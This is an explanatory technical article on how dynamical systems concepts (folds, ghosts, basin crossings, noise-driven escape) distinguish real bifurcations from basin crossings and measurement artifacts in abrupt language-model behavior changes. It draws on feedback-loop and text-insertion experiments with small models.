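# Telling bifurcations from basin crossings and measurement artifacts in abrupt AI behavior changes

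## States, parameters and attractors in an AI system

A small change in an AI system's input, settings or training sometimes produces a large, abrupt change in its behavior. Dynamical systems theory, the branch of mathematics that studies how quantities change over time according to a rule, has several explanations for such a jump. Researchers have begun to apply them to language models, the systems behind chatbots, which produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Which explanation is correct matters in practice, because a push in the right direction can restore the old behavior only if that behavior still exists as an option.

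In *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops*, Kaplanski (2026) had OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini continue a text for 30 steps. Each continuation was added to the text, and only the most recent 12,000 characters were kept. Partway through, Kaplanski inserted a passage written to fit the text. When the passage was about 40 tokens long, roughly two sentences, half of the runs ended in a different cluster of outputs from a paired run without the insertion.

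The insertion may have pushed the loop from one settled pattern into another that already existed, which is a basin crossing. Because the inserted text stays in the transcript for a while, it may instead have changed the conditions so much that the old pattern disappeared, which is a bifurcation. The old pattern may also have survived but shifted too fast for the loop to follow, which is rate-induced tipping. In a steep crossover, another possibility, there is only one settled pattern for each amount of inserted text, and it changes steeply but smoothly as the amount grows. The jump may also be a metric artifact, because the metric counts even a small drift across the edge of a cluster as a complete switch. Chance certainly accounts for part of the jump, since two undisturbed runs from the same prompt already ended in different clusters about 35% of the time. Ashwin, Wieczorek and colleagues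 (2011), in *Tipping points in open systems*, similarly distinguished bifurcations, noise and overly rapid change as causes of sudden climate change.

### One equation with two settled states

A single equation is enough to define the terms:

dx/dt = λ + x − x³

Here x is the *state*, the quantity that the rule changes from one moment to the next, and λ is a *control parameter*, which someone sets from outside and the rule does not change. Holding λ at its current value gives the *frozen system*. Wieczorek, Xie and Ashwin (2021), in *Rate-Induced Tipping*, build their theory of changing conditions on the frozen system because it shows where the state would settle if conditions stopped changing.

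When λ = 0, the rate of change is x − x³, which is zero at −1, 0 and +1, so a state placed exactly on one of these points stays there. The slope of x − x³, which is 1 − 3x², determines what happens after a small displacement. At −1 and +1 the slope is −2, so the displacement shrinks in proportion to e^(−2t). At 0 the slope is +1, so the displacement grows in proportion to e^t. The points −1 and +1 are therefore *attractors*, and 0 is not. Wieczorek and colleagues define an attractor more generally as a bounded set of states that the rule maps onto itself, that all nearby starting states approach, and that contains no smaller set of the same kind. It can be a single point, as here, or a cycle of states that the system repeats.

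The *basin* of an attractor is the set of starting states that lead to it. Every x above 0 leads to +1, and every x below 0 leads to −1. The *basin boundary* is the set of points that border a basin without belonging to it, and here the only such point is 0. This system is *bistable*, meaning that it has two attractors under the same conditions.

This system can move from −1 to +1 in two ways. The first is a push that takes x past 0 while λ stays fixed, and −1 remains an attractor afterwards. The second is a change in λ. At λ = 0.2, the attractors are at about −0.88 and 1.09 and the boundary is at about −0.21, so a push of 0.67 is enough where a push of 1 was needed before. If λ is large enough, the lower attractor vanishes and no push is needed. A record of x that shows only the jump could have come from either.

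At λ = 0, an observer who stops too early might also mistake 0 for a third attractor. A state that starts at 0.1 reaches about 0.9 by time 3, but one that starts at 0.001 has only reached 0.02.

### Terms for language models

A language model works from a *context*, the text available to it at one step, including instructions and earlier turns. For each token in its vocabulary it computes a score z, and a formula turns the scores into the *next-token distribution*, the probability of each token coming next:

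p_i = exp(z_i/T) / Σ_j exp(z_j/T)

T is the *temperature*. If two tokens' scores differ by 2, the odds favor the higher-scoring token by about 55 to 1 at T = 0.5, 7.4 to 1 at T = 1 and 2.7 to 1 at T = 2. Software then draws a token at random from the distribution, adds it to the context and repeats the step. A *seed* is the number that fixes these random draws. In training, a seed fixes choices such as the starting weights and the order of the examples.

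The *weights* are the numbers in a model that training adjusts. Practitioners also call them parameters, but here "parameter" always means a control parameter. *Fine-tuning* is further training on a smaller, more specific set of examples, and a *checkpoint* is a saved copy of the weights at one point in training. A *steering vector* is a fixed list of numbers that software adds to the model's internal activity while it runs, which changes the model's behavior without changing its weights. A *persona* is a recognizable character or set of dispositions that the model's answers express, such as a patient tutor or a hostile stranger.

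### Three settings for a claim

A bifurcation is a qualitative change in the attractors of a frozen system, or in their stability, as a control parameter passes a critical value. Anyone who claims that a model went through a bifurcation therefore has to name a state, the rule that updates it, and the parameter, or the claim has no definite meaning.

Paige, Patterson and Hastings (2026), in *Towards a unified framework for multiple stable states in ecological systems*, note that whether something counts as a state or a parameter is often a modelling choice. A workable criterion is to treat a quantity as a state if it responds quickly to the system's own dynamics, and as a parameter if it responds very slowly or not at all. By this criterion, a model's weights are parameters during a conversation, when they stay constant, and part of the state during training.

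| Setting | State | Update rule | Control parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation or feedback loop | The text in the context, or an internal vector | The model, plus the rule that builds the next context | Temperature, steering strength, the weights |
| Training | The weights | The training algorithm | Learning rate, mix of data, coefficients in the training objective |
| Comparison of model sizes | None that carries over | None between sizes | Size only labels separate systems |

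The clearest example of the first setting is in *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback* (Jones, 2026), which removes random sampling from the loop. The model receives a fixed prompt followed by one vector. The loop then averages the vectors for all the tokens in the vocabulary, weighted by their next-token probabilities, and feeds this average back in place of the previous vector. This internal vector is the state, and in Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small open model, it consists of 896 numbers. The model's weights define the update rule exactly, and the control parameters are the temperature T and the steering strength α. Jones made the main steering vector by averaging the model's internal vectors over eight philosophical sentences and subtracting the average over eight neutral ones.

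This loop has attractors in the full sense. At α = 0.0642 and a temperature of about 0.70, it settles from its standard start into a three-step cycle that repeats "The existence". With the same settings but a start on another cycle, it repeats "is it". Jones also proved that attracting cycles of length two and three coexist at one setting, using interval arithmetic, which keeps guaranteed bounds on every rounding error.

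Jones's loop also shows how a change of settings can look like a bifurcation without being one. Jones ran the loop from the same starting point across a grid of settings and examined eight places where the output switched from one family of cycles to the other. At two of them, one family ended. At two others, both families existed and were attracting on both sides of the switch, so only the basin containing the starting point had changed. The other four cases stayed unresolved.

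In an ordinary chat, the state is text, and the update rule consists of the model and the procedure that writes its output into the next context. Kaplanski varied that procedure separately. When the loop replaced the whole context at every step, an inserted passage changed the end state in nearly every run, simply because the passage itself became the next state. When the model received the passage for one step but its own output became the next state, the end state changed in only 12 to 32% of runs. The apparent ease of redirecting such a loop therefore comes mostly from the replacement rule.

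Text loops can still show something close to an attractor. In *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models* (2025), models that paraphrased a text 15 times in a row fell into short repeating cycles, and alternating the prompts or the models disturbed these cycles only slightly. The second finding is stronger evidence of an attractor, because repetition alone does not show that a system returns to its cycle after a disturbance.

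Training has a different state, the full list of weights. Plain gradient descent, the simplest training algorithm, replaces a weight w with w − ηL′(w), where η is the learning rate and L′ is the slope of the loss L, the error that training tries to reduce. If L = aw²/2 with a above zero, each step multiplies w by 1 − ηa. The point w = 0 is an attractor when η is below 2/a and repels when η is above it, so it loses stability at a critical parameter value. The state, rule and parameter are all explicit in this system. Jones points to exactly solvable models of deep networks in which gradient descent goes on to cycles of doubling length and then to chaos.

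Reports of abrupt change during fine-tuning usually concern a model's answers, which depend on two systems. The weights are the state of the training system and the slowly changing parameters of the conversational system they define. If answers differ sharply between two checkpoints, the weights may have jumped from one region to another, or they may have drifted smoothly while the conversational system lost an attractor. Training runs also commonly stop on a schedule, whether or not the weights have settled, so a finished model may not be at an attractor of the training system.

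The sudden gains known as emergent abilities appear in comparisons of models of different sizes, which do not form a trajectory. Developers usually train each size as a separate run, and no state passes from a model with 7 billion weights to one with 70 billion. Basin crossing and rate-induced tipping require a state that something can push or leave behind, so neither applies to this comparison. "Bifurcation" could at most mean that some system defined at every size has different kinds of attractor in small and large models. Even that is hard to establish, because sizes come in a few widely spaced steps, the states have different dimensions, and other details of training tend to change along with size.

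Jones ran the feedback loop in fifteen models with 0.5 to 72 billion weights and treated each as its own system. The results did not vary simply with size. Across eight test prompts, the 14-billion-weight Qwen2.5 model was chaotic (it wandered without settling into a repeating text) at 9 to 17 of 48 temperatures, compared with 0 to 7 for the 7-billion-weight model.

Ecologists face a similar problem when they observe many lakes or reefs at one moment and treat them as a stand-in for one site observed over a long time. According to Paige and colleagues, this substitution works only if the sites share the same general conditions, fall into several basins and have had time to settle. Otherwise, two clusters in the data (*bimodality*) may reflect differences between the sites even if none of them is bistable. Models of different sizes, by definition, don't share the same general conditions. Repeated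 training runs at one size that differ only in their seeds come much closer to doing so.

### Why a claim about an attractor needs a time horizon

Jones's loop keeps its prompt and window fixed, and Jones calls ordinary sampled text with a growing context a different system. A growing context can never return to an earlier state, because every step makes it longer. Only some feature of the text, such as its topic or tone, can settle, and the researcher has to specify which.

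Once the context reaches its maximum length, the oldest tokens drop out as new ones arrive, so the same context can recur exactly. Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues (2024) showed in *Large Language Models as Markov Chains* that a sampled model with a limited context is a Markov chain, a process in which the current state alone determines the probabilities of the next state. The chain never returns to shorter contexts, and any full-length context can eventually lead to any other because the temperature formula gives every token a probability above zero. The chain therefore has exactly one stationary distribution, a set of long-run frequencies that it approaches whatever the prompt was.

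Strictly speaking, then, a model of this kind cannot be bistable. A friendly persona and a hostile one may each last for thousands of tokens, but neither is permanent, so they should be called long-lived states. How long they last depends heavily on temperature. Zekri and colleagues tested a toy model with a two-token vocabulary and a three-token context. At temperature 0.2, the chain had not reached its stationary distribution after a million steps. It took 300 steps at temperature 1 and 30 at temperature 2.

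For a full-size model, the theorem does not guarantee convergence on a useful timescale. The upper bound on the distance from the stationary distribution is multiplied by 1 − 2ε for each context length of new text, where ε is the smallest probability of getting from one full context to another in that many steps. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens and a context of only 1,000 tokens, there are about 10^5176 full contexts, so ε cannot exceed 10^−5176. In real models, the prompt's influence may well fade far sooner than the theorem guarantees.

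At temperature zero, a common setting, nothing is random, so a loop with finitely many possible contexts must eventually repeat itself exactly. For simple models that predict from a fixed number of preceding tokens, *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* (2026) gives a sufficient condition for a single stationary distribution: every context can eventually lead to every other, and the chain does not cycle with a fixed period. Software often sets the probability of unlikely tokens to zero before drawing one, which can break the first part of this condition. A conversation could then stay in one set of contexts forever.

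Outside such cases, a usable claim has to specify the size of the disturbance, the number of steps within which the behavior returns, and how many more steps it lasts. Changing the number of steps can change the result. In 30-step runs of loops that kept the full transcript, Kaplanski found that runs that had jumped to another cluster after an insertion were less likely to stay there if the insertion was 2,000 or 3,000 tokens long than if it was 1,500. Extending the runs to 80 steps shrank this difference by 73%, leaving it statistically indistinguishable from zero, so it may not reflect a property of the basins. Claims about loops without random draws also need to specify a number of steps. Jones took two samples of 192 settings that short scans had labelled chaotic and ran each setting for 100,000 steps. In one sample 16 settings settled into a repeating text, and in the other 49 did, in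 one case only after 97,500 steps.

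## When the attractor itself disappears

In the example equation, dx/dt = λ + x − x³, the lower attractor sits at −1 when λ = 0 and disappears when λ rises above 2/(3√3), or about 0.385. The state stops changing where λ = x³ − x. For negative x, the curve x³ − x climbs to a maximum of 0.385 at x = −1/√3, about −0.577, and then falls to zero at x = 0. When λ is between 0 and 0.385, two negative values of x satisfy the equation, the attractor to the left of the maximum and the basin boundary to the right. They approach each other as λ rises and merge at 0.385. Above that value neither exists, so every starting state leads to the upper attractor, which has moved to about 1.15 by the time they merge.

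This event is a *fold*, or saddle-node bifurcation. Ashwin and colleagues use "B-tipping" for any abrupt change that a bifurcation causes in this way.

### Slow recovery before the fold

To see what happens near the fold, write x = −1/√3 + u and λ = 2/(3√3) + δ. Then u is the distance from the point where attractor and boundary merge, δ is the distance past the fold, and the equation becomes

du/dt = δ + √3u² − u³

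Close to the merging point the last term is too small to matter. Before the fold δ is negative, so call the remaining distance μ = −δ. The attractor then lies at u = −√(μ/√3), and the slope there is about −2.63√μ. Since the slope determines how quickly a small disturbance shrinks, recovery slows in proportion to the square root of the distance to the fold. The full equation gives these values:

| Distance below the fold | Lower attractor | Basin boundary | Time for a small disturbance to shrink by a factor of e |
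|---|---|---|---|
| 0.385 (λ = 0) | −1.00 | 0.00 | 0.5 |
| 0.04 | −0.72 | −0.42 | 1.8 |
| 0.01 | −0.65 | −0.50 | 3.6 |
| 0.0025 | −0.61 | −0.54 | 7.4 |

Near the fold, each time the control parameter's distance from it shrinks by a factor of four, recovery takes about twice as long and the gap between the attractor and the boundary halves. Smaller and smaller pushes, or a little noise, can therefore move the state across the boundary before the parameter reaches the fold.

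*Universal finite-time scaling* (2024) derives the exponent of one half for folds in general, not just this equation. *Saddle-node bifurcation in interfacial morphology selects battery degradation phase* (2026) predicts the same exponent for a battery cell, which should recover more slowly from small changes in current, temperature or pressure as it nears a fold. Early-warning tests look for this kind of slowing.

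### The ghost after the fold

Just past the fold, δ is positive, and du/dt is positive but very small near u = 0. A state that starts at the old attractor therefore moves slowly through this region before it jumps. If we leave out the cubic term and add up the time spent at each value of u, the total passage time is π/√(√3δ), or about 2.39/√δ. This is about 24 time units at δ = 0.01 and about 48 at δ = 0.0025. The full equation gives nearly the same times, 23.4 and 47.3, for the trip from x = −1 to x = +1. At δ = 0.01, the state spends more than 18 of the 23.4 time units within 0.2 of the point where the attractor vanished.

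Mathematicians call this slow region a *ghost*. According to *Generalized saddle-node ghosts and their composite structures in dynamical systems* (2026), the flow around a ghost keeps the direction it had at the fold, and the main difference is that the resting point is gone. A ghost therefore looks like an attractor if the observation is short enough.

If a push had carried the state out of a surviving basin, pushing it back to −1 would restore the old behavior for good. At 0.01 past the fold, the same push back only delays the state's departure by another 23 time units, so a lasting repair requires lowering λ.

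The delay also makes it harder to tell when the attractor vanished. The attractor disappears at λ = 0.385, but if λ rises by 0.001 per time unit, the state does not leave until λ reaches about 0.40. An observer who takes the value of λ at the jump as the critical value will overestimate it.

Kuehn (2008), in *Scaling of Saddle-Node Bifurcations*, sets out when the inverse-square-root law holds. In the standard form dx/dt = r + x², the time spent between −1 and +1 is 2·arctan(1/√r)/√r, which grows like 1/√r as r shrinks to zero. Other smooth one-variable systems follow the same law if the parameter directly shifts the rate of change and the graph of dx/dt against x has a quadratic bend where the equilibria merge. The law also holds with any number of variables, because only one direction in the state space is slow near a typical fold, so it can apply to a network with hundreds of variables.

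The law doesn't hold without these conditions. If the bend is quartic instead of quadratic, the passage time grows like r^(−3/4). If there is a sharp enough corner, as in r + √|x|, the passage time stays finite as r approaches 0, and the ghost hardly delays the state. Most calculations inside a language model are smooth, but mixture-of-experts models send each token through only a few of many sub-networks. The output can jump where the selection changes, so a fold there might happen without warning.

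### Bifurcations without a jump

Many bifurcations are much less dramatic than a fold. Ashwin and colleagues describe how Thompson and Sieber classify bifurcations by where the state goes afterwards. In a *safe* bifurcation, the attractor loses stability, but the state settles on another one close by. In an *explosive* one, the state ranges more widely but keeps returning to the old neighborhood. In a *dangerous* one, the later behavior is unrelated to the earlier behavior. The fold in the example equation is dangerous because the nearest remaining attractor is far away.

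Gradient descent on the loss (w² − 1)²/4, an example from *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (Farid, 2026), undergoes a safe bifurcation. The loss has minima at w = −1 and w = +1, and each attracts nearby weights as long as the learning rate η is below 1. When η exceeds 1, a weight near +1 overshoots on every step and settles into alternating between two values. This is called *period doubling* because the cycle now takes two steps. The two values lie √(1 − 1/η) apart, which is 0.03 at η = 1.001 and 0.22 at η = 1.05. The qualitative change happens at exactly η = 1, but any coarse measurement of w would show only a gradual spread.

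Some bifurcations in Jones's language-model loop do not appear in its visible text. As the steering strength rises, the three-step cycle that repeats "The existence" repeatedly doubles its period. Jones located nine doublings, the last where a 768-step cycle loses stability. At the early doublings, the most probable token at each position stays the same, and only its probability starts to alternate from one repetition to the next. Along a line of 1,400 settings in another part of the parameter range, Jones found 182 that were chaotic. In 65 of these, the most probable token repeated exactly for all 2,000 recorded steps, although the probabilities never settled into a cycle.

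A bifurcation can leave the output steady, and a jump in the output can have other causes. Establishing that a bifurcation took place requires finding the attractor and demonstrating that it loses stability or disappears at a particular parameter value.

### A fold computed in a language model

Jones did this for Qwen2.5-0.5B. Each step of the feedback loop replaces the current vector x with the weighted average

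F(x) = Σ_t p_t(x) e_t

Here e_t is the vector that represents token t inside the model, and p_t(x) is the probability of t as the next token, which depends on the temperature T. The steering strength α sets how much of the steering vector Jones added to the model's internal activity after layer 12 of 24, and α = 0.07 means 7% of the typical size of that activity. Some practical methods also feed such averages back into the model. Soft Thinking, for example, uses them in place of sampled tokens while a model reasons, although its context grows, unlike the one here.

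Because the loop contains no random draws and F is smooth, we can compute the stability of any cycle from its *multipliers*, the factors by which one trip around the cycle scales small deviations in different directions. A cycle attracts if every multiplier is smaller than 1 in magnitude. One multiplier reaches +1 in a fold and −1 in a period doubling.

At a temperature of about 0.77, the two-step cycle "is it" attracts nearby states when α is slightly below 0.0628. Jones followed this cycle and an unstable partner as α increased, and found that they meet and vanish at α = 0.06279827. The critical multiplier there equals 1 to within about 3 parts in 10¹³. The next largest is 0.037, so deviations in all other directions die out within a few trips, and the problem reduces to one variable, u:

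new u = u + aε + bu²

Each application of the formula covers one full "is it" cycle, and ε is the distance of α past the fold. The formula is the step-by-step counterpart of δ + √3u² in the example equation. Jones calculated a and b from the network's first and second derivatives instead of fitting them to observed trajectories, so the formula's results are real predictions.

Past the fold, the formula predicts how many cycles the loop needs to get through the ghost. Jones started the network at one end of a short, fixed stretch around the ghost and counted the cycles until it left at the other end. At distances past the fold of ε = 0.000003, 0.00001, 0.00003 and 0.0001, the network took 144, 71, 34 and 14 cycles, exactly as predicted. These counts fall faster than the inverse-square-root law alone implies, because at the larger distances the slow region extends beyond the stretch Jones timed.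 The predictions take this into account.

When Jones let the loop run freely at ε = 0.00001, it stayed close to the vanished "is it" cycle for 40 to 70 cycles at a time, broke away in a short burst, and then returned to the slow region. Someone reading a hundred tokens of this output could easily conclude that "is it" was still an attractor.

The ghost also helps to explain the longer repeating texts that appear past the fold. They begin with ". This", continue with N pairs such as "is it", and end with "is a is a". If a passage lasts in proportion to 1/√ε, a text with N pairs should appear at a distance proportional to 1/N². Jones fitted a law of this form to some of these texts, then used it to predict where longer ones, with periods of 22 to 30 steps, would begin. The predictions were within 3% of the actual distances. The exponent is less certain than this accuracy suggests, since a freer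 fit puts it between 2.13 and 2.45, depending on which texts it includes.

### Forecasts made in advance

The results at this first fold helped Jones develop the explanation, so they are a weak test of it. A stronger test used a separate implementation, which located four other folds, calculated a and b at each, and forecast the passage times. The 48 forecasts covered four distances and three starting points at each fold: the entrance of the slow region, its middle, and a point displaced sideways from the entrance. They were split into two rounds of 24. Jones fixed each round's forecasts before its test runs began, but designed the second round after seeing the results of the first.

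The equation gives two slightly different forecasts, depending on whether the formula is applied step by step or the steps are treated as a continuous flow. Over both rounds, the continuous version was within one cycle of the measured time in 42 of the 48 cases, and the step-by-step version in 39. The step-by-step version was the main forecast in the first round, and the criterion was that all 24 forecasts had to be within one cycle. One forecast was 61 and the measured time was 59, so the round failed. The continuous version got all 24 right, and Jones made it the main forecast for the second round. Seven of the first-round forecasts were easy to satisfy because they were for five cycles or fewer.

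All six misses of the continuous version occurred at the fold of a six-step cycle. There, the network crossed the first half of the slow region faster than expected, and the measured times were 3.1 to 5.2% shorter than forecast. Jones did not find the reason but suggests that terms missing from the quadratic formula may matter. Even with these misses, the agreement is hard to explain without a fold, because the forecasts ranged from 1 to 155 cycles and had no adjustable constants. Jones also cites an earlier study of a small transformer trained on one task, in which the same kind of calculation predicted the delay at a fold without fitting.

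### Two loops at identical settings

The folds are high-precision numerical results, but Jones proves mathematically that two attractors coexist at α = 0.06468 and a temperature of about 0.71. The proof puts a tiny box around each point of a suspected cycle and uses interval arithmetic to bound everything the network can do to states inside the boxes. If a suitably corrected version of the cycle equations maps the boxes into their own interior, the boxes contain exactly one cycle.

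Jones showed that each cycle attracts by bounding the size of small deviations after repeated trips around it. The bounds for one and two trips were too loose to prove attraction, because deviations can grow for a while before they shrink. After eight trips, any sufficiently small deviation is at most 0.00000002 of its original size for the two-step cycle and 0.0011 for the three-step cycle. Jones also proved that the most probable tokens spell "is it" in one cycle and a blank line followed by "The existence" in the other.

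This proves that the loop is bistable, since both cycles exist with the same weights, prompt, temperature and steering. A steep crossover cannot produce such a pair because it has only one settled behavior at each setting. The proof does not establish how large the basins are. The neighborhoods proven to lead to each cycle have radii below 10⁻²⁰⁰, and which cycle the loop reaches from its standard starting point has been observed numerically but not proved.

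The strength of the evidence also depends on how carefully the computation was checked. For an earlier proof of the same kind, about an eight-step cycle, a separate program rechecked the final inequalities but not the most computationally intensive step, a long series of large matrix products, which was run only once. The proof also assumes that the interval arithmetic software works correctly.

### A sharp edge that was a basin boundary

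Jones maps the loop's behavior across steering strengths and temperatures, starting from the same state at every setting. One of the maps has a straight edge at a temperature of about 0.70, where the settled cycle's strength of attraction changes abruptly. This edge is a basin crossing, though it looks like a line of bifurcations. Two six-step cycles exist on both sides of the edge, and the starting state falls in the basin of one cycle above it and the other below it.

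Jones checked this at two neighboring points on opposite sides of the edge, and both cycles were present and attracting at each point. Their largest multipliers were about 0.18 and 0.6, far from the value of 1 that a fold requires. Jones then located the temperature of the edge at one steering strength, to the limit of the computer's precision. A loop started there lingered near a third six-step cycle, which repels in a single direction. Like the point 0 in the example equation, such a cycle lies on the boundary between two basins, and a state close to the boundary stays near the cycle for some time before moving to one side.

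The repelling cycle also gave a numerical prediction. Its unstable multiplier is 1.2625, so deviations grow by about 26% every six steps. The loop should therefore linger near the cycle 25.74 steps longer each time the temperature's distance from the edge shrinks by a factor of e. Jones measured 25.78 steps on one side and 25.75 on the other, using 17 temperatures on each. Finally, Jones redrew the map with a random starting token at each setting, and the edge disappeared. A true bifurcation line would have stayed in place, because it is a property of the loop and does not depend on where a run begins.

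Identifying a fold therefore requires measuring how the delay grows near a switch, not just observing that behavior slows. Halving the distance to this basin boundary adds about 18 steps, however small the distance already is, whereas close to a fold, each fourfold reduction in distance doubles the passage time.

### How far the result extends

Jones's study is a single-author preprint. AI agents wrote and ran the code and drafted text under Jones's direction, and other AI systems checked the results. The code, test designs and failed attempts are public, but Jones reports no replication by another research group. Jones also chose which cycles to examine after looking at the maps, although the passage forecasts came before their tests.

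Nearly all the detailed work concerns a model with half a billion weights, which is very small by current standards. Jones also found chaos mixed with periodic windows in larger models, including Llama-3.3-70B, and in Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 and 7 billion weights these windows again crowd toward the fold of a short cycle. But the forecasts and proofs are all for the smallest model, and their numerical values depend on the prompt. Across 18 other prompts, the chaotic settings overlapped with those of the main prompt by only 1 to 37%, so a critical steering strength measured with one prompt is weak evidence of its value for another.

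The largest gap is between this loop and ordinary text generation, where the context grows and software draws each token at random. Jones measured the effect of random draws. Very close to the fold, the loop's stays near the vanished cycle averaged 120 steps. They fell to 7.8 steps when Jones fed back the average of 8 randomly drawn tokens instead of the full weighted average, and to 10.5 steps with 64 tokens. With a single drawn token, as in normal generation, such stays became rare. A fold in an ordinary chatbot, if there is one, may therefore not produce the long delays that made the folds in this loop identifiable.

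Jones recommends mapping a continuous-feedback system's bifurcations before steering it, rather than assuming that its behavior changes smoothly with steering strength. The study did not test whether this advice applies to ordinary generation, nor did it test any safety property. Jones cautions that this kind of instability is not evidence of misalignment.

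## When the state is pushed into another basin

In a *basin crossing*, the state moves over a basin boundary while the attractor it leaves still exists, whereas a fold removes the attractor. Either many small random disturbances add up to push the state across, or a single large one does. Ashwin and colleagues call departures caused by noise "N-tipping" and point out that noise can tip a system without a bifurcation.

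### How long noise takes to cause an escape

Noise enters the example equation as a small random kick at every moment:

dx = (λ + x − x³) dt + σ dW

Here dW is a random increment with mean zero and variance dt, and σ is the noise strength. At λ = 0 and σ = 0.1, x typically stays about 0.05 from the attractor at −1. The boundary is 20 times as far away, so a crossing requires an extremely unlikely series of increments in the same direction.

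To calculate how unlikely, we can use the *potential* V(x) = x⁴/4 − x²/2 − λx. Its downhill slope, −V′(x), equals the rate of change in the equation without noise, so x behaves like a ball rolling through a landscape with two valleys. The attractor a lies at the bottom of one valley, and the basin boundary b is the top of the hill between them. The height difference ΔV = V(b) − V(a) is the *barrier*. For weak noise, Kramers' law gives the average time until the state escapes:

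mean escape time ≈ 2π / √(V″(a) · |V″(b)|) × e^(2ΔV/σ²)

In *Kramers' law*, Berglund (2011) traces the law's exponential part to van 't Hoff and Arrhenius, and the factor in front of it to Eyring and Kramers. Mathematicians first fully proved the version for several variables in 2004.

In the example, V″(x) = 3x² − 1. At λ = 0, V is −0.25 at the attractor and 0 at the boundary, so the barrier is 0.25. The curvatures are 2 and −1, which makes the front factor 2π/√2, or about 4.4. With σ = 0.1 the exponent is 0.5/0.01 = 50, and the mean escape time is 4.4 × e⁵⁰, or about 2 × 10²² time units. The same calculation at higher values of λ gives:

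| λ | Barrier ΔV | Exponent 2ΔV/σ² | Mean escape time at σ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.250 | 50 | 2 × 10²² |
| 0.1 | 0.158 | 31.5 | 2 × 10¹⁴ |
| 0.2 | 0.082 | 16.3 | 7 × 10⁷ |
| 0.3 | 0.025 | 5.0 | 1,300 |

The lower attractor exists in every row, since it only disappears at λ = 0.385. Stronger noise shortens the mean escape time, as a lower barrier does. At λ = 0, doubling σ to 0.2 reduces it to about 1.2 million. The formula is only accurate when the barrier is several times larger than σ²/2. At λ = 0.35 and σ = 0.1, the barrier is only 1.3 times as large, so the formula no longer applies.

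Escape times vary widely around their mean. In Berglund's sketch of the reason, the state has the same small chance of escaping in each equal window of time, however long it has already stayed. The probability that it stays longer than s times the mean escape time therefore approaches e^(−s) as the noise gets weaker. At λ = 0.3, about 7% of runs would escape within 100 time units, while about 10% would still be in the old basin after 3,000.

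A regular series of jumps is hard to explain by noise alone. Ashwin and colleagues describe a simple climate model by Sutera in which noise switches the Earth between a warm and a cold state on a timescale of about 100,000 years. This timescale matches the observed average, but the model doesn't explain why the changes appear to be periodic.

### When noise and an approaching fold act together

Suppose someone raises λ from 0 to 0.3 and the state jumps a thousand time units later. Without noise, the state would have stayed, because its attractor still exists. Without the change in λ, the same noise would have taken about 10²² time units to cause a jump. Since the jump depended on both, it makes little sense to ask which was the real cause. It was a basin crossing, because the old attractor still existed when the state left, but it happened so soon because the system was close to a fold. Ashwin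 and colleagues likewise note that tipping can result from a combination of mechanisms.

This also affects estimates of the critical value, because the state can jump when λ is well below that value or somewhat above it. If λ rises by 0.00001 per time unit at σ = 0.1, the escape formula implies that half of all runs jump before λ reaches about 0.30. If λ rises ten times as fast, the noise has less time to cause a jump, and half the runs have jumped by the time λ is between 0.32 and 0.33. Without noise, the state leaves only after the fold, at about λ = 0.40 in the faster sweep described earlier.

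In a chat, the random choice of tokens provides the noise, but nobody knows a potential for a system whose state is text. Many systems with several variables have no potential, because their motion can circulate as well as run downhill. Berglund explains that the exponential law still holds for a broad class of such systems if we replace the barrier with a measure of how hard the noise must push to move the system along the easiest path out of the basin. *Generalisation of the Eyring-Kramers transition rate formula to irreversible diffusion processes* (2015) covers the full formula for such systems, including the front factor.

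Kaplanski draws a landscape for text loops by taking the negative logarithm of how often the loop visits each region. In a system with a potential and constant noise, this would recover the true landscape up to scale, because the long-run density is proportional to e^(−2V/σ²). This isn't guaranteed for a text loop, and Kaplanski treats the landscape only as a description. For language models, then, Kramers' law serves only as a qualitative warning that a small change in conditions may enormously shorten the life of a behavior without removing its attractor.

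### A single large push

Whether a single push causes a crossing does not depend on chance. The required push gets smaller as λ rises, and is only 0.45 at λ = 0.3. Direction also matters, because a push to the left from −1 never causes a crossing, however large it is. In a system with many variables, the size of a push alone is therefore a poor guide to whether the state will cross.

A temporary change in conditions can also push the state into another basin. For example, the state starts at −1, and λ rises from 0 to 0.5 and later returns to 0. The lower attractor does not exist while λ is 0.5, but the state needs about 5 time units to get from −1 to 0. If the change lasts 4 time units, the state returns to −1 afterwards, but if it lasts 6, the state goes on to +1, even though the attractor at −1 exists again. Text inserted into a conversation may work like this.

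### Pushing a language-model loop

Kaplanski's experiments measure how much text it takes to move a loop out of a settled pattern, and whether it stays moved. They used gpt-4o-mini, an older, small OpenAI model, with a replication on gpt-4.1-nano, which is also small, so the numbers may not carry over to current systems.

For each starting text, two runs continued undisturbed, and a third received an inserted passage at step 15 of 30. The main experiment had 200 disturbed runs at each of eight passage lengths, from 20 to 400 tokens, all at temperature 0.8. After each step, a separate model turned the last 4,000 characters into an *embedding*, a list of 1,536 numbers that places similar texts near each other. Kaplanski reduced each list to 10 numbers and used an algorithm to sort the reduced lists into 12 clusters. These clusters stand in for basins, but the algorithm would return 12 clusters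 even if the loop had one attractor or none.

In 34.7% of 600 pairs, two undisturbed runs from the same starting text ended in different clusters. For example, about this rate would result if each starting text led to one cluster 78% of the time and to one other 22% of the time. Early random choices may decide which of several basins a run enters, noise may carry a settled run over a boundary later, or the clustering may split one broad region into pieces. The rate fits all three explanations, but it is still the baseline for measuring any effect of an insertion.

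| Inserted tokens | Ended in a different cluster from the paired run | Excess over undisturbed pairs | Jumped at the insertion and stayed in the new cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 41.5% | 6.8 points | 3.5% |
| 50 | 51.0% | 16.3 points | 7.0% |
| 200 | 62.0% | 27.3 points | 13.0% |
| 400 | 67.0% | 32.3 points | 16.0% |

The excess understates the share of runs that the passage redirected, because some of those runs would have ended in a different cluster anyway. If the passage sends a share q of runs to clusters that their paired runs never reach, and the rest diverge at the usual 34.7%, the observed rate is q + 0.347(1 − q). This makes q about 25% at 50 tokens and 49% at 400. On this assumption, the roughly 40 tokens that bring the raw rate to one half redirect only about a quarter of runs. The 40-token figure is uncertain, with a 95% interval from 8.5 to 242 tokens, because the experiment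 used only five families of starting texts.

Runs change cluster much more often than they escape for good. At 400 tokens, 69 of the 200 runs changed cluster at the insertion. Of these, 32 stayed in the new cluster, 13 returned to the old one, and 24 moved on to a third. But 134 runs ended in a different cluster from their paired run, so at least 65 of these had no visible jump at the insertion.

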